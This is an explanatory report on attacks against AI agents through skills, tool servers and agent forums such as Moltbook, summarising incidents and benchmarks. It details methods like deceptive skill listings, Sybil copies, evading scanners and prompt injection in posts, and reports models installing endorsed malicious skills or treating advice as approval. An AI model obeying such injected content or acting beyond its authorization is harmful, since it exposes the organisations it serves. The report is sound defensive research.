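Skills give an agent instructions, while tool servers carry out actions for it. A malicious server can therefore do harm even when the agent behaves correctly. The best-known case involves postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through Postmark, a service companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security firm Koi found that the package was secretly copying every message to its developer.

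The package was on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Its developer had copied the code of Postmark's genuine tool server and published it under the same name. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had never published its server on npm. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, and developers recommended the tool to colleagues. Version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code that added a hidden recipient to each email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September. A public register of malicious packages listed it nine days later (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

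If the freight company's agent had used this server to email its weekly report to one manager, the server would have confirmed that the email was sent. The second recipient would not have appeared in the agent's context window, so even a model that was fully resistant to prompt injection would not have detected the theft. The company could have found the second address in its email logs, where Koi advised users to look.

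Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that the developer received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads each represented an organisation actively using the package and sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents this as a guess, and it looks high because ThaiCERT gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, barely more than Koi's figure for a single week. Nobody has published a count of the emails that the developer received.

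After Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Existing installations went on copying emails until their owners removed them.

### When the agent chooses the skill

In the cases so far, a person could have chosen the skill or server, but agents increasingly search for them on their own, and attackers have adapted. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the business browser company Island, describes over 800 GitHub repositories that posed as skills or tool servers and delivered malware. These repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries, and some registries had copied the attackers' installation instructions. Island classed 62% of the repositories as aimed at business or software-development work.

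Island's researchers asked three AI products for a free skill or tool server without giving them a link. Gemini listed a malicious server first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start. Claude Code recommended a harmless skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it recognised the danger and refused. Island does not give the number of runs, so the test gives no failure rate. In the examples it describes, the products passed links or instructions to the user but installed nothing themselves.

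*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) measures what makes an agent pick one skill over another. Its test framework, SkillSec-Eval, uses 327 genuine skills for business tasks such as managing databases and customer records. Most of the selection tests used 177 of these skills, which had similar functions, and 440 user requests. For each request, search software shortlisted the five skills whose descriptions matched it best. A model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then chose one based only on the names, descriptions and declared permissions, without access to the instructions that the skill would give it.

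The researchers added malicious skills with different kinds of deceptive listings and counted how often the model chose them once they reached the shortlist.

| Content of the malicious skill's listing | Times chosen | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, badges or endorsements | 68 of 149 | 45.6% |
| False claims, such as greater speed or keeping data on the user's machine | 105 of 385 | 27.3% |
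| Understated permissions | 20 of 176 | 11.4% |
| A plain copy of an honest skill's description | 16 of 162 | 9.9% |
| A direct order to choose this skill | 9 of 192 | 4.7% |

The model mostly resisted open commands but was easily swayed by praise in a skill's description. Models are trained to resist prompt injection, but an endorsement looks like legitimate evidence of quality. When the same model first removed invented endorsements and other promotional wording from the listings, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 8.7%, which suggests that such wording caused much of the effect. The endorsements were only text in a description, and an agent cannot tell a real certificate from an invented one unless it can check the marketplace's own records.

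Attackers can also crowd legitimate skills off the shortlist. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence. Badhe and colleagues simulated this by publishing several differently worded copies of a malicious skill. When a language model had optimised the wording, at least one copy reached the shortlist for 91.8% of requests, and the copies took an average of 2.8 of the five places. Even a model that compares the candidates carefully may then be choosing mostly among copies of the same malicious skill.

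These figures come from one model and a simulated marketplace. The researchers tested the shortlist and the final choice separately, so multiplying the two rates would not reliably estimate how often a complete attack succeeds.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) found a similar weakness in tests of four models with 100 popular ClawHub skills. Each model chose between an original skill and a copy that worked identically but had a more persuasive description. The models picked the copy in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

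They also tested a search ranking modelled on ClawHub's, which takes popularity into account:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The logarithm keeps very popular skills from dominating every search, but it also gives early downloads the most weight. Under this formula, a skill's first 100 downloads raise its score as much as the next 10,100. An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit of fake popularity from a small number of false downloads.

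A skill may not even need downloads to outrank a rival in search. Saha and colleagues added a short text to skills so that they better matched likely searches. Altered versions with 579 downloads, the average in their sample of ClawHub, outranked the originals in 74% of cases. In a separate test on newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads beat the originals in 94% of comparisons at launch, and in 40% after the originals had an hour to collect downloads.

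## Can checking a skill before installation make it safe?

Checking skills before installation keeps out many malicious ones, but it cannot make a skill safe. Scanners miss some attacks and flag many harmless skills. A skill that passes may behave differently later if it relies on outside content, and skills that are harmless separately can cause harm when an agent uses them together.

### What scanners examine

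A scanner is a program that inspects a skill's files and reports anything that looks dangerous. The simplest scanners check the files against rules that describe suspicious patterns, such as a script that reads stored passwords and then opens a network connection. These scanners are fast, need little computing power, and always give the same result for the same files. But a rule catches only what its author anticipated. Rules can also flag harmless text. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied six scanners and found keyword rules that flagged harmless uses of the word "ignore" as prompt injection.

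Other scanners use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions and code fit its stated purpose. For example, the freight company's delivery-report skill needs to read the order database but not the passwords saved in a browser. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, uses an agent that explores the files, compares the description with the code, and then reviews its findings to remove false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models can also remove correct findings, because they sometimes identify a threat and then classify it as harmless or outside their task.

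A reviewer can also run a skill in a sandbox and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines such test runs with the other two methods. A test run shows real behaviour, but only under the conditions of the test. There is also little to record when the harm is in what the agent writes, such as a biased recommendation.

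Not all marketplaces scan skills, and those that do use different scanners. According to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub runs AI-Infra-Guard, SkillSpector from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a rule-based scanner of its own. Skills.sh uses services from three security companies. SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, has no scanner.

### How many malicious skills scanners catch

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 3,944 malicious skills for measuring how well scanners work. Attackers had published 703 of them, and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. The researchers generated the other 3,214 because the published ones were too alike. Of the 703 published skills, 86.3% required a false prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc, and 81% came from two accounts.

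To cover a wider range of attacks, the researchers defined 108 combinations of attack method (code, written instructions or both), type of harm and location within the skill. A language model with its safety refusals removed wrote attacks for each combination and disguised them as ordinary skills. A coding agent then ran each candidate in a sandbox. Monitoring software recorded the activity, and a second model judged whether the intended behaviour had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed this check. Two researchers examined 300 of them by hand and agreed with every label.

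For attacks that consist only of instructions, a candidate also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused. The collection can therefore be used to test whether scanners recognise hostile content, but not to measure how often that content would succeed against a careful agent.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues added 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. They tested nine scanners in 12 configurations. The table gives seven of the results.

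| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 (63.6%) |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
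| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

No scanner combined a high detection rate with few false alarms. Sentry's full version missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. VirusTotal had almost no false alarms but missed nearly four in five malicious skills. The test probably understates VirusTotal's false alarms, because all the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

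Scanners had the most trouble with attacks written as instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but only 74.8% of instruction attacks. It caught just 35.8% of skills that get the agent to put biased or false content in its answers. The financial adviser skill that passed ClawHub's checks did its harm this way. Sentry's full version was the exception and caught more than 91% of every type. A company worried about skills that steer its purchasing decisions therefore can't rely on a scanner's overall score.

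VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 published skills, about four times its rate on the full collection. Most of the published skills delivered ordinary malware, and it caught 99.3% of those, but it found only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills, 193 remained, of which they could confirm 148 as malicious. A high score on published attacks may therefore mean that a scanner detects the same few campaigns many times. The generated skills have the opposite weakness, since some represent attacks that criminals may never use.

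*MaliciousSkillBench* found the same trade-off with skills from sources that its detectors had not seen in training. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Run without a language model, Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector each flagged about 1% of the harmless skills or fewer, but Cisco's scanner caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones and SkillSpector caught none.

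Yang and colleagues report better results across seven datasets. The best scanner used by any marketplace, Cisco's with the Qwen3.6 model, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Skill-vetter, a free tool that no marketplace in the study used, missed 7.0% and flagged only 6.3%. A scanner's performance depends heavily on the model it uses. On one set of published skills, AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Organisations therefore can't tell much about a scanner's quality from its name on a marketplace listing unless the listing also gives the model.

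Combining tools doesn't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Guo and colleagues paired ordinary software scanners with tools that detect prompt injection. When an alert from either tool was enough, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged every harmless one. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. Each type of tool examines only half of the evidence, but the signs of an attack often lie in a mismatch between a skill's instructions, its code and its stated purpose.

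### Why most warnings can be false

Even a scanner with a good detection rate can produce mostly false warnings, because harmless skills greatly outnumber malicious ones. Take a hypothetical marketplace with 10,000 skills, 2% of them malicious, and a scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The scanner would flag 180 malicious skills and 980 harmless ones, so about 84% of its warnings would be false.

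| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 warnings are correct, or about 16%. In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

share of warnings that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The share of malicious skills matters as much as the scanner. At ESET's figure of roughly 0.3%, the same scanner would catch 27 malicious skills and raise 997 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct. A higher detection rate doesn't solve the problem if false alarms rise with it. If 2% of skills were malicious, a scanner with the rates of Sentry's full version would miss only about 3 of the 200 malicious skills, but it would flag almost 2,300 harmless ones, so about 8% of its warnings would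 be correct.

The true share of malicious skills is hard to establish because experts disagree about individual skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a review of 359 skills that detectors had flagged on real marketplaces. The reviewers judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were security testing tools, which can attack systems by design but do not target their own users. The reviewers could not settle the remaining 121, about a third. Yang and colleagues also rechecked the 157 skills that an earlier study of 98,380 had confirmed as malicious, and agreed with that verdict on only 95.

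False warnings can cause harm when people get used to them. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues examined. Employees who don't want to give up nearly half the marketplace may ignore its warnings, including the correct ones.

### What the surrounding project can explain

A scanner that sees only a skill often lacks the information to tell whether a sensitive action is legitimate. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the project around a skill could provide that information. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

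Differences between the marketplaces' skills may explain part of this gap, but scanners also disagreed about the same skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then drew a random sample of 3,000 cases from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based check had rated as serious risks. Each case was a skill in a particular GitHub repository (the online folder that holds a project's files). They could examine 2,887 of the cases, and used a language model to compare each skill with the project's documentation and code. A skill that manages cloud servers, for example, has good reason to handle login keys if it belongs to a cloud-management project.

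With this context, only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two scanners had already flagged all 2,887, so this percentage does not estimate how many skills overall are malicious. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. The automated comparison cost about one cent per case, cheap enough for a marketplace to run regularly.

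The result is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 cases are safe. The model received only short extracts from each project, and the manual check covered only 18 repositories. The sample also excluded ClawHub, which had the highest share of flagged skills, because its listings have no surrounding GitHub project.

An attacker can supply a convincing context too. The attacker who imitated Paperclip in July copied the entire project, so the skills would have matched the code around them. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a repository that looks harmless, and they present their score as a way to decide which warnings to review first.

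### When a skill changes after the check

A scan covers only the files the scanner received, not the web pages, programs or servers that the skill uses later. Like the financial adviser's product list, this outside content can change without triggering a new scan.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past every scanner it tried by using outside content that could be changed. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but this count is unconfirmed. Anthropic's documentation also warns about skills that fetch outside content, because that content can change.

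A skill can also come under someone else's control. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to GitHub instead of storing their own copies. If a developer renames a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and publish different files at the address the marketplace still lists. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories, supplying 121 skills, that could be taken over this way. Half of the skills with download figures had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the account names themselves to keep attackers out and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies, as ClawHub does.

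AIR's *Plugin4Shell* gives a much larger figure for takeovers: 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These numbers are AIR's own, and it sells protection against such attacks.

The usual defence is version pinning, in which the agent software accepts only one exact version of a package, identified by a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the package's contents, and it changes if they change. Some installation routes lack this protection. In a guide to securing plugins for the coding agent Claude Code, Red Hat (2026) warns of updates with no pinned version or hash. A user who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever the repository contains at that moment.

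Pinning works only if the agent software checks that what it installed matches the pinned version. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, AIR disclosed in September 2026 that four widely used coding agents skipped this check and could install altered code as if it were the approved version. Constantin reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September.

Even correct pinning protects only the package, and so does a signature. If the packaged instructions send the agent to an outside page, that page can still change. A skill is much easier to review if it includes everything it needs.

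### When harmless skills combine

A scanner that judges one skill at a time can also miss harm that arises only when skills are used together. Suppose the freight company installs one skill that finds files containing customer data for privacy checks, and another that uploads reports to a shared website. Each skill works correctly, but an agent with both might take the file names from the privacy check and upload those files to the website.

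*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill composition risk. The paper describes it with a graph, G(h) = (V, E(h)), where V is the set of skills available to the agent, E(h) is the set of links between them, and h is the context, meaning the current task and what has already happened in the session. A link runs from one skill to another if the first skill's output can affect the second skill's input, the agent's decision to use the second skill, or the agent's judgement of whether the second skill is safe.

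The same skills may interact in one task and not in another. For example, the privacy and upload skills have no connection while the agent is only checking files, but they become linked when someone asks it to publish its findings.

A path is a sequence of linked skills. Its risk is:

r = a × q

Here *a* is the probability that the agent follows the path, and *q* is the probability that the path ends in harm if the agent follows it. For example, if an agent uses the privacy and upload skills together in 30% of sessions, and 20% of those sessions expose customer files, the risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. A company could reduce *a* by keeping the two skills in separate agents, or reduce *q* by preventing the upload skill from reading customer files.

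Approving skills one by one becomes less informative as an agent collects more of them, because risk grows with the number of possible paths through them. Xie and colleagues approximate the chance of harm on at least one of N paths as 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the average risk per path. With 20 skills, there are 380 ways to use one skill followed by a different one. If each had a 0.1% risk, the total risk would be about 32%. This overstates the risk for most companies, because many pairs of skills will never interact. Xie and colleagues also caution that the formula is an accounting aid and does not mean that real failures are independent.

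They study three mechanisms:

- **Capability flow:** one skill finds a target and another acts on it, as with the customer files.
- **Trust transfer:** a favourable report from one skill makes the agent more willing to accept something risky. For example, a security-review skill describes a package as safe, and the agent installs it without further checks.
- **Authorization confusion:** the agent treats information or advice as permission. A skill might note that a refund request has the right documents, and the agent then approves the payment although no manager has done so.

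#### How SCR-Bench tests the three mechanisms

Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench to measure these effects in simulated environments. A trial counts as a successful attack only if the agent takes the harmful action, such as changing a mock system or approving a risky request, rather than just describing it.

The capability flow experiment tested nine models on 150 pairs of skills, with five trials for each pair and condition. In each pair, one skill could find a target and the other could act. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted on the same target it had found. No attack succeeded when the agent had only the finding skill, and the average success rate was 1.4% when it had only the acting skill. The average rose to 33.6% when the agent had both skills and an ordinary task description that did not tell it to form a harmful chain.

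That average covers very different results across models. DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 91.5% of trials and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5%. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.5. The same two skills can therefore pose very different risks to a company depending on which model it uses.

To test trust transfer, the researchers asked agents to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. In one condition, the request came without a recommendation, and in the other, a review or security skill had first assessed the harmful skill favourably. Each model had 401 trials per condition.

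| Model | Harmful installations without endorsement | With endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (0%) | 101 (25.19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 (0%) | 401 (100%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0%) | 387 (96.51%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22 (5.49%) | 392 (97.76%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0 (0%) | 401 (100%) |
| Average rate | 1.10% | 83.89% |

Opus 4.5 completed none of the capability-flow attacks under the ordinary task description but installed the harmful skill every time after an endorsement. A model that handles one kind of combination safely may fail completely at another. The newer Opus 4.6 did much better but still accepted a quarter of the harmful skills.

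The large difference between the two conditions is strong evidence that endorsements affect installation decisions. The test did not compare sources, so it doesn't show whether an endorsement from a skill is more persuasive than one from a web page or a message. Either way, companies install security-review skills to make their agents more careful, and a false or mistaken review can make those agents less careful.

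In a test of authorization confusion, ten models decided whether to approve 118 risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. They approved 15.7% when given unrelated background information, 27.0% when given an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had given strong advice that did not amount to permission.

This is the weakest of the three findings. The rise from 15.7% to 27.0% involved no advice from another skill, so context alone accounts for much of the effect. In a subset of 52 cases, models approved 18.4% of requests after a skill had reported facts without recommending a decision, compared with 14.6% with unrelated information and 35.1% with the related task description. Such a skill therefore seems to add little risk. Models also varied widely. With strong advice, Kimi-K2 approved 88.4% of the requests in the main test, while GPT-5.4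 approved 7.3%, slightly fewer than it did without the advice.

#### How common risky combinations are

SCR-Bench uses pairs of skills that the researchers designed to interact, so it does not measure how often ordinary skills form dangerous combinations. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They listed ten forbidden sets of abilities, such as reading files combined with sending data over a network. On their own, 651 of the skills had none of these sets, and these 651 formed 211,575 possible pairs.

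Automated rules flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden set of abilities. A person then reviewed a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden set, with help from two language models. About 18% were real risks when the sample was weighted to represent all the matches. Under a further assumption, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky, or roughly 8,600 pairs in a fraction of one marketplace.

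Wang and colleagues also asked models directly to carry out harmful actions and varied which skills the agent had. The models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. In another test, with risky pairs of skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in all 39 trials, whereas Sonnet 4.6 refused. The researchers conclude that installed skills determine what an agent can do, and the model determines whether it does it.

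This is consistent with the capability-flow result from SCR-Bench. An agent with a general command line can already read files and send data, so extra skills may add little when somebody openly asks for harm. Under SCR-Bench's ordinary task description, nobody asked for harm, and the agent connected the skills by itself. The two studies suggest that skill combinations matter most for agents with few general-purpose tools and for harm that arises during routine work.

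A marketplace can't check for forbidden combinations of skills when a publisher uploads one, because it doesn't know which other skills each user has. The deploying organisation has that information. Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a thousandth of a second to compare a new skill with those already installed, though it recognises only the ten forbidden combinations on its list.

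### Whether imperfect scanning is still worthwhile

Scanning can greatly reduce a company's risk even if most warnings are false. In the invented marketplace of 10,000 skills, 2% were malicious before the scan, compared with 0.23% (20 in 8,840) of those that passed it. A company that picked 20 skills at random would have a 33% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if it didn't use a scanner, and about a 4% chance if it picked only from skills that had passed.

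False alarms also cause fewer problems for a company than for a marketplace. The company would have to replace two or three of its 20 choices, which is easy when the marketplace offers similar skills. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would shut out 980 harmless ones. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each of the 1,160 warnings instead, the work would take 290 hours. A company can therefore reasonably use a stricter scanner than a marketplace would.

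Scanning also makes some attacks harder to carry out. ClawHavoc relied on many near-identical packages that delivered known malware, which VirusTotal now catches almost every time. Attackers can try to avoid this detection by putting hostile instructions in the skill's text, but hiding the instructions can make them less effective. In MalSkillBench's checks, 62.5% of the generated attacks with concealed text passed, compared with 89.7% of those disguised by the skill's whole apparent purpose. These rates include attacks that the agent noticed and refused, so they are only a rough guide to effectiveness.

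The comparison also shows a limit to the argument about costs. Simple scanners struggled to detect the disguise that passed most often. The rules-only version of Sentry's scanner caught 8.5% of the skills that used it. The full version, which includes a language model, caught 97.6% of instruction attacks overall. A marketplace that relies on rules alone may therefore push attackers towards a method that works well and that it can rarely detect.

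Several of the scanners that marketplaces use are open source, so an attacker can privately test a skill against them and revise it until it passes. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, and concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package while an attacker can keep adjusting it. Once a version passes, the attacker can reuse it under many names. Scanning is therefore likely to deter careless mass campaigns more than a patient attacker with a valuable target.

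Better scanners will close some of these gaps. Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, and its combined score for detection and precision rose in eight of nine tests, by up to 22.7 percentage points. But even a better scanner cannot predict what an outside web page will contain next month, and an attacker can easily change that page. The freight company would therefore gain most from scanning if it also refused skills that take their instructions from outside the package.

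## How are agents manipulated through the posts and messages they read?

Attackers manipulate agents with posts and messages that contain disguised commands or use ordinary persuasion to make a harmful action look sensible. The best-studied case is Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Researchers have counted thousands of hostile posts there but have much less evidence that agents obeyed them. In one test, agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses opened a link that researchers had planted, but opening a link does not mean an agent was compromised.

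### How a post reaches an agent

An agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill that takes its instructions from outside the package. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that the skill has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat, the OpenClaw scheduler for recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. Without a request from its owner, it checks the feed and may comment or post.

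Whoever controls the checklist can change what all these agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes in 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared them with 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March. Rate limits and content filters changed agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day.

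Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the checklist has agents fetch both the newest posts and a list of popular ones called "Hot". New posts stayed near the top of the main feed for only minutes because automated accounts were flooding it with cryptocurrency spam, while some posts stayed on the Hot list for more than 17 days. An agent that fetched the list every half hour for 17 days would have received the same post 816 times.

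Votes can give an attacker repeated chances to manipulate the same readers. The number of replies is a poor guide to how many readers a post has, because agents commented again on posts they had already seen, which took some threads past 100,000 comments. Repeat voting did not inflate vote counts in the same way, because an agent's second vote cancelled its first.

### Why the reader cannot tell who wrote a post

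Moltbook shows an account name with each post, but readers can learn little from it about who wrote the post. An agent's owner can dictate a post word for word, and one person can run many accounts. In early February, Moltbook tried to keep people out by introducing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people and machines apart. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can still get past it by hand or with the help of a language model. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes joining the site posing as a bot and finding mostly spam and scams.

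In Moltbook's first days, a post might not have come from the account named on it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a configuration mistake that let anyone read and change the site's entire database. The database held 1.5 million authentication tokens, secret codes agents send with requests to show which account they are using. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send private messages as that agent.

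If the freight company's agent had used Moltbook, a thief with its token could have sent the carriers' agents a false delivery address in the company's name. The token would not have given the thief access to the company's server or to the agent itself. But the carriers' agents would have seen a message from the correct account, with nothing to show that someone else had written it.

The database also contained 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations included keys to other services, such as OpenAI's, so Moltbook's mistake exposed accounts outside Moltbook. Wiz found that it could edit existing posts, and changed one as a test. An attacker could have inserted a prompt injection into a popular post that agents were fetching.

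Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last known gap about three hours later. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site then went offline for about 44 hours and reset all tokens, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Wiz does not report whether anyone misused the database before the repair, but it warns that the mistake casts doubt on posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. Several of the studies below use this data.

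### How much of the content was hostile

10a Labs examined 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February. A language model separated harmless posts from harmful ones, then sorted the harmful ones into three classes. If a post fitted more than one class, the model put it in the most serious.

| Class | Typical content | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
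| Manipulative | False authority, appeals to fear, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful but unclassified | | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful | | 41,793 | 18.28% |

The headline figure of 18.28% depends mostly on the manipulative class, which is the least reliable. When experts checked about 400 posts from all the classes, they disagreed with the model most often about manipulation. 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. For example, it includes anti-human rhetoric, which an agent may write as role-play without trying to make another agent do anything.

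The malicious category is better supported because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts the model had flagged. Some urged agents to install untrusted skills, reveal secret keys or run commands on their host machines. Others offered cheap access to a model through a stranger's server, which could read everything the agent sent. Such posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about how to run an agent, so an owner could not avoid them by keeping an agent out of a few bad communities.

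Even this class includes posts that were not attacks on agents. Its second-largest group, from two accounts, consisted of false predictions that civilisation would collapse. The review of flagged posts cannot show how many attacks the model missed, and 10a Labs gives no error rates.

Other studies counted different things and reached different shares.

| Study | Material | What it counted | Result |
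|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 28–31 January | Posts with prompt injection | 506 (2.6%) |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 28 January–5 February | Matches for seven types of attack | 15,915 (3.3%) |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 137,014 items | Prompt injections in seven categories | 13,799 (10.1%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | Malicious posts | 3,378 (1.5%) |

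The first study is *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched for text patterns and reports a result of about 4%, although its totals yield 3.3%. Of the matches, 61.5% were ready-made requests to Moltbook's own software that would make an agent take an action on the site, and only 3.7% were prompt injections in the traditional sense. A pattern search can also flag a post that quotes an attack to warn others about it.

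*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* also reports a rate of 18.85% for a smaller first sample, but its counts for that sample (4,209 injections in 47,735 items) give 8.8%. The paper attributes 27% of the injections in that sample to one agent, compared with 3.1% in the larger sample, so a single busy account can evidently distort a small sample.

The best-known claim about a single attacker also rests on small numbers. Riegler and Gautam traced 61% of attempts to plant ready-made requests in comments (17 of 28 comments) and 86% of manipulative content (18 of 21 pattern matches) to one account. The account dominated those categories in the first three days, but so few cases cannot show that one attacker dominated Moltbook. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this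 way.

10a Labs found stronger evidence that harmful posts are concentrated in a few accounts. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 harmful posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The 7,179 posts make up about 17% of all the harmful posts in the study. The share of hostile content is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers.

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) offers a calmer view. It classed 66.6% of posts as neutral in tone and 19.5% as positive, and described Moltbook as closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" (a flood of worthless machine-written text) than to a catastrophe. However, tone is a weak test of security, because a request to install a malicious skill can be polite. Brach and colleagues also found passwords, secret keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases in public posts.

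### Whether agents acted on what they read

A hostile post succeeds only if an agent reads it, the model accepts the request, and the agent has the tools to carry it out. Counts of posts don't measure any of these steps, and 10a Labs says it did not try to measure compromises. Riegler and Gautam call manipulation between agents effective in their report's summary, but their data show only that people attempted it.

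Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as those that warned other agents. Another 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. The 4.9% is not an estimate of successful attacks, because an agent can write that it has followed an instruction without doing so, or follow one without replying.

To measure whether agents act on the posts they read, Zenity Labs researchers published posts on Moltbook about improving coordination between agents and included a harmless link to a website they controlled. In less than a week, the site received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses. The researchers used several accounts and voted for their own posts, a small Sybil attack that Moltbook did not prevent.

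Zenity Labs' test, in which agents opened a page linked from Moltbook posts, is the best evidence that posts there could make agents act outside the platform. A page that an agent opens enters its context window and can carry a longer and more harmful injection than the post. But many agents open links as part of their normal work, and a model that opens a page may still refuse to install a program or reveal a key. Zenity Labs did not test whether other people's agents would take those further steps.

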